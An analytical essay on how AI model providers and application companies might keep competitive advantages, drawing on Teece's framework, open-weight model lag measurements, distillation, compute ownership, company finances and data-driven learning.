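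The British record company EMI invented the CAT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. Hospitals needed training and servicing, which General Electric and other established medical equipment suppliers already provided. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the article, also describes Royal Crown, a small drinks company that sold the first cola in a can and the first diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which had far better distribution, copied both almost at once.

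Some complementary assets give their owners no power. A running-shoe factory can make shoes for anyone, so an inventor can hire one. Mazda's rotary engine, by contrast, needed specialised repair shops. Drivers wouldn't buy the engine without them, and the shops had little other use.

### A forecast from 2024

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's questions to foundation models in *Old Moats for New Models* (2025), written in 2024. "Moat" is business slang for a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

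They thought patents would do little to stop copying. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Secrecy works better, because a provider can hide its weights, its training data and the tricks its engineers have learned by trial and error. But they doubted secrecy could keep new companies out for long. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, startups and academic groups were basing 30% of their new language models on Llama or two models derived directly from it.

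The remaining source is complementary assets, of which Azoulay and colleagues list six: computing power for training, the systems that serve a model to users, safety work, benchmarks, training data that aren't public, and learning from users. Large companies hold most of these, so the paper forecasts that a few firms will control foundation models and that newcomers will mostly build applications on top of them, as they do on smartphones. The best hope of avoiding this was a "rogue" giant that gave its models away, and Meta was the obvious candidate.

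The market of late 2026 matches this forecast only in part. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks which developers offer the best model at a given price. The number of developers at this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and they kept their places for only a few months. The total number of developers making language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, halving about once a year. Eight is still a small number, and the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, but such rapid price cuts suggest that these companies face strong competition.

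Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, as Azoulay and colleagues had feared it might not. Open-weight models still survived because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek kept releasing them. Both companies were founded in 2023, so the barriers to making a strong model were lower than the researchers' forecast implied.

The forecast was more accurate about who owns the scarce inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the best models, yet they depend on larger companies for computing power.

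The economist Joshua Gans raises a different objection, that the assets people can name today may not be the ones that matter. In the 1990s, he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the wires into people's homes. The main winner was Google, which didn't exist when regulators began worrying about the wires. It won by solving the internet's biggest problem, which was finding anything useful. Gans admits he doesn't know what the equivalent problem is for AI. His argument is a good reason to be cautious about any forecast, but a company can't base a plan on it.

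### Having the best model

"We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", an internal Google memo leaked in May 2023, warned that outside developers working with open models were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million. Much of the argument rested on cheap fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, which let people improve a leaked model in days.

The memo was too optimistic about how soon open models would catch up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models on four benchmarks, scaling the scores so that each era's best result was 100. Llama 2, which Meta released two months after the leak, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model closed that gap until July 2024.

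The delay is now much shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates an average delay of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those with secret questions, which developers can't train on.

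| Measurement | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, on the same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (same analysis) | 8 to 10 months |

These figures depend on the tests used. Raschka's method puts Meta's Llama 3.1 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o that May, and by SemiAnalysis's comparison, no open model matched it until December. All the figures also leave out models that providers have built but not released.

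The gap also narrows or widens with each release. On October 23, Kimi scored 55 on another index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It cost half as much as Opus. Six weeks later, it trailed the leading closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*).

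Followers can also learn from the leader through distillation, which means training their own models on its model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $40,000 at OpenAI's list price, which is very little for a company that trains large models. DeepSeek showed how well the method works in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its own R1 model, to train much smaller Qwen and Llama models. That month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models too. Providers forbid this in their terms, but a distiller with many accounts can be hard to tell from ordinary customers. A follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone, and a provider can make copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning or keeping its strongest model private. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the recent catching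 up is due to distillation.

A provider can therefore charge a premium for its newest model for only a few months, and only on work that older models do badly. To keep the premium, it has to keep releasing better models. Anthropic seems to see its position this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it can "close the loop", meaning have its AI improve itself. If one provider managed that well before the others, a three-month lead could grow instead of shrinking, and the past three years would be a poor guide to what happens next.

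Competition from open models depends on companies continuing to give them away. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, to estimate why companies do this. They estimate that the immediate benefits covered less than half the cost, and conclude that companies open their models to learn from what outside developers do with them and build better ones later. But their method assumes that companies choose sensibly, so it counts whatever the immediate benefits don't explain as a future benefit. If learning is the motive, a company might close its models once it has learned enough or has taken the lead.

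### Computing power, and who earns the money

Computing power looks generic by Teece's definition, since the same chips can train anyone's model. An inventor can usually rent generic assets cheaply, but a few companies own most of the computing power, and demand has exceeded supply. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI processors in 2023 and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend $660 billion in 2026.

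*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) also stresses computing power, data and talent in explaining the industry's structure, and describes competition among the leading developers as fierce. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which leaked in June 2026 and which the Financial Times checked. The figures below come from *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary. The "everything else" row is the remainder.

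| OpenAI in 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Research and development | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 |
| Everything else, including the cost of running its services | 9.08 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 |

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, which was half its total costs and more than its revenue, and investors covered the shortfall. The payments were this large partly because a contract gave Microsoft a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). Microsoft's profit on these payments is not public, but as the owner of the complementary asset, it was paid while OpenAI was losing money.

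The same accounts give a range for OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The margin was at most 54%, because Microsoft alone received $6.05 billion of that direct cost. It was at least 31%, which assumes that the whole $9.08 billion in the table was direct cost. OpenAI therefore made money on its services before paying for research and marketing. A lead over open-weight models now lasts roughly three months, and three months of research at the 2025 rate cost $4.8 billion.

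Anthropic's finances look healthier. Its prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz explains that most of the loss arose because a rising share price forced Anthropic to revalue notes it had issued, and that its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Parekh notes that quarterly revenue now exceeds spending on computing. The risk is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, highlights $441 billion, while Mowshowitz and Parekh put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably measure different things.

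Few application companies publish comparable accounts, because most are private. Arithmetic at list prices can still show how much their margins depend on the model they rent. Suppose a company charges $20 a month and the average customer uses 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens.

| Model | Cost of tokens per customer | Left from $20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $32 | −$12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $16 | $4 |
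| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $8 | $12 |

Cheaper models raise a company's margin until its rivals also switch and cut their prices. Lower prices per token don't guarantee lower bills. The OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

Computing power gives the most lasting advantage to the companies that own it, though they could lose some of that advantage if they build more data centres than customers need. It can't set an application company apart from a competitor that rents the same chips, but a shortage can hold a company back, as Cursor found with Composer.

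### When does learning from customers give a lead?

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, noted that the software for deep learning, the technique behind language models, was often free, and that a company needed plenty of good data and a distinct product to profit from it. Many application companies similarly say that their advantage is data no one else has, since anyone can rent the model.

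The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". The table draws on the examples in their later article, *Is knowledge power?*

| Question | Data help a lot | Data help little |
|---|---|---|
| How much do customers value what the company learns? | TikTok's recommendations | A smart television's, since buyers care more about the picture |
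| Does learning level off early? | No, in driver-assistance systems, where rare events matter | Yes, in thermostats, which soon know a household's habits |
| Can a rival copy the improvement without the data? | No, when it lies in how a call centre assigns its calls | Yes, when it is a visible software feature |
| Can a rival get similar data? | No, in the case of TikTok users' preferences | Yes, in the case of spam or security-camera footage |
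| Do one customer's data help the others? | Yes, in traffic maps | No, in thermostats |

Data that go out of date quickly give only a brief lead, which is a problem in finance, where markets keep changing. A company with less data can still win if it learns faster, for instance because it has a better algorithm.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that each doubling of the examples adds about the same quality, so learning levels off as examples accumulate. Keeper Tax added 500 examples a week. By this rule, its second week of examples would have improved quality about as much as the next two weeks together, the four after that, or the eight after that.

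Suppose a rival starts collecting data 26 weeks after the leader, at the same speed. After a year the leader has 26,000 examples and the rival 13,000, so the leader is one doubling ahead. After three years they have 78,000 and 65,000, and the lead has shrunk to about a quarter of a doubling. A head start therefore fades, but a leader that collects data twice as fast because it has twice as many customers stays at least one doubling ahead for as long as it keeps that larger customer base.

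A small lead in accuracy can still be worth a lot. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Mobileye, whose software warns drivers of collisions. The software might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data and need far more to reach 99% or 99.99%, but people need those last few points to trust it with their lives. The same few points would be worth much less to a bank sorting complaints, because a misfiled complaint costs it only a couple of dollars.

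### Do general models shorten the lead?

A general model lets a newcomer start with what the leader had to learn from its customers. If a plain prompt now works as well as a model trained on 16,000 examples, a rival with no data effectively starts with 16,000 examples, and a company with 26,000 has less than twice as many.

This has already happened in speech recognition. Users of Nuance's Dragon software once had to train it to their own voices. It improved as each person used it, which discouraged them from switching. Developers then pretrained systems on large collections of speech, and these systems worked for almost anyone. Many companies could soon sell automated phone services and meeting transcripts without first collecting any customer's voice.

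Šuppa and Kopčan's experiment supports the same conclusion for text. A fine-tuned open-weight model came close to the performance of published methods with only about 1,000 labels, although some of those methods used older models, which tilts the comparison in the fine-tuned model's favor.

A company's advantage therefore depends less than it did on how many examples it holds and more on whether rivals can get any. A few hundred complaints sorted by a bank's own staff may be all a supplier needs, but a supplier that has never worked with the bank has none.

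Even exclusive data may not give a company a lasting advantage. The startup x.ai (no relation to Elon Musk's AI company) sold an assistant that arranged meetings by email. In 2015 its founder, Dennis Mortensen, argued that Google was no threat despite owning Gmail and Google Calendar, because it had no records of people negotiating with a software agent. He was probably right about the data. But Bizzabo, an events company, bought x.ai in 2021 and closed the scheduling service. A general model can now write such emails from a short instruction.

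### The data flywheel

Data creates a flywheel only if customers notice the improvement it brings and the improvement attracts more customers. Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning* concludes that these effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. A messaging service becomes useless to someone whose friends have left it, whereas a complaint classifier trained on half as much data is only slightly worse.

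Model makers may have a better chance of a lasting advantage than application companies, because they have more users and can retrain the whole model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models could pull ahead of open-weight ones through reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. The makers of an open-weight model don't see what most of its users do, because it runs on other people's computers. The same article predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation, where there is less to learn.

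There is little evidence that this loop already works at scale. Azoulay and colleagues thought it too early to say whether training on human feedback would favour the companies with the most users. If such training gave a decisive advantage, ChatGPT's users should have kept OpenAI well ahead, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index in December 2026. Providers' existing data don't clearly keep others out either. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that developers can buy training data or get them free, and the arrival of Moonshot and DeepSeek supports that view.

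Application companies have an advantage in collecting data on outcomes. A general provider sees a request and an answer, but often not what happened next. A company whose software also handles the result can record whether the customer accepted a refund or a court rejected a filing. Such records are good training data, and they are just as useful for testing a rented model.

### Distribution and brand

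Distribution can matter more than invention. Royal Crown sold a diet cola before Coca-Cola and Pepsi did, but they overtook it because they had stronger distribution. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate insulin decades after their patents expired. In AI, Google can put its model in its own browser and Meta can put one in WhatsApp, without having to persuade anyone to download a new app.

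Reaching customers is expensive for a newcomer. OpenAI had one of the best-known products in the world in 2025 and still spent 44% of its revenue on sales and marketing. Its fame has not secured its lead, either. Parekh compares Anthropic to a Pepsi that has become the industry's Coca-Cola, at least for now, even though ChatGPT reached the public first.

Business customers choose differently from consumers. A hospital may accept an AI feature from its current records software supplier under the existing contract, even if a startup's version is somewhat better. This gives established software companies an advantage that they can keep when they change the underlying model. They can lose it if the startup's version is so much better that customers accept the trouble of a new contract.

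### Becoming part of a customer's work

A supplier can also become hard to remove once its software connects to the customer's records, follows the customer's approval rules and keeps the logs that auditors ask for, and the customer's staff have learned to use it. Like Mazda's engine and its repair shops, the software and the customer's procedures are worth more together than apart.

Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning from one customer and learning across customers. What a supplier learns about one customer makes that customer less likely to leave, but it doesn't help the supplier win the next one. A supplier that also improves its product for everybody is better protected. For example, a company that processes insurance claims might learn one insurer's rules and also learn to spot new kinds of fraud from the claims of all its insurers.

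Coding agents weaken this advantage. Much of the work of integration is connecting programs and moving old records, and a rival can now use a model for a good part of it. Open standards such as MCP cut the work further. Other parts, such as winning approval from a hospital's security team, are harder to speed up. The OECD expects worries about security to grow as agents gain access to more company systems, which could raise the cost of switching and favour large suppliers that bundle AI with security products.

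### Knowing how to test and run models

Skill in choosing, testing and correcting models is the least visible possible source of lasting advantage. Azoulay and colleagues count benchmarks among the complementary assets and describe much of model training as a craft that engineers learn by practice. An application company's equivalent is a collection of real cases with known answers, plus people who can tell why a model failed on them.

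Public rankings are a poor substitute for a company's own tests. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tested models on a self-assessment quiz for kidney specialists. The open models did much worse than GPT-4 and Claude 2, although they seemed to be catching up on leaderboards at the time. Open models also lag closed ones by longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests the same problem. A company that relied on a public ranking could choose a model that does well on familiar tests and badly on the company's own work.

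A good test set also stays useful when the model changes, while fine-tuned weights usually don't. A company that can switch as quickly as Logic did benefits from each price cut and new release before its slower rivals.

This advantage can be lost, because people can leave and take the skill with them, and for a simple task a competitor can put together 500 labelled cases in a few weeks. MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* also quotes Azoulay as saying that for safety expertise "the only games in town are the big players". That is probably true of testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it is less true of testing whether a model reads a discharge letter correctly, where the scarce people are experienced nurses and doctors. Companies in such fields can build tests that a model provider would struggle to copy, particularly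 when the correct answer becomes known only months later.
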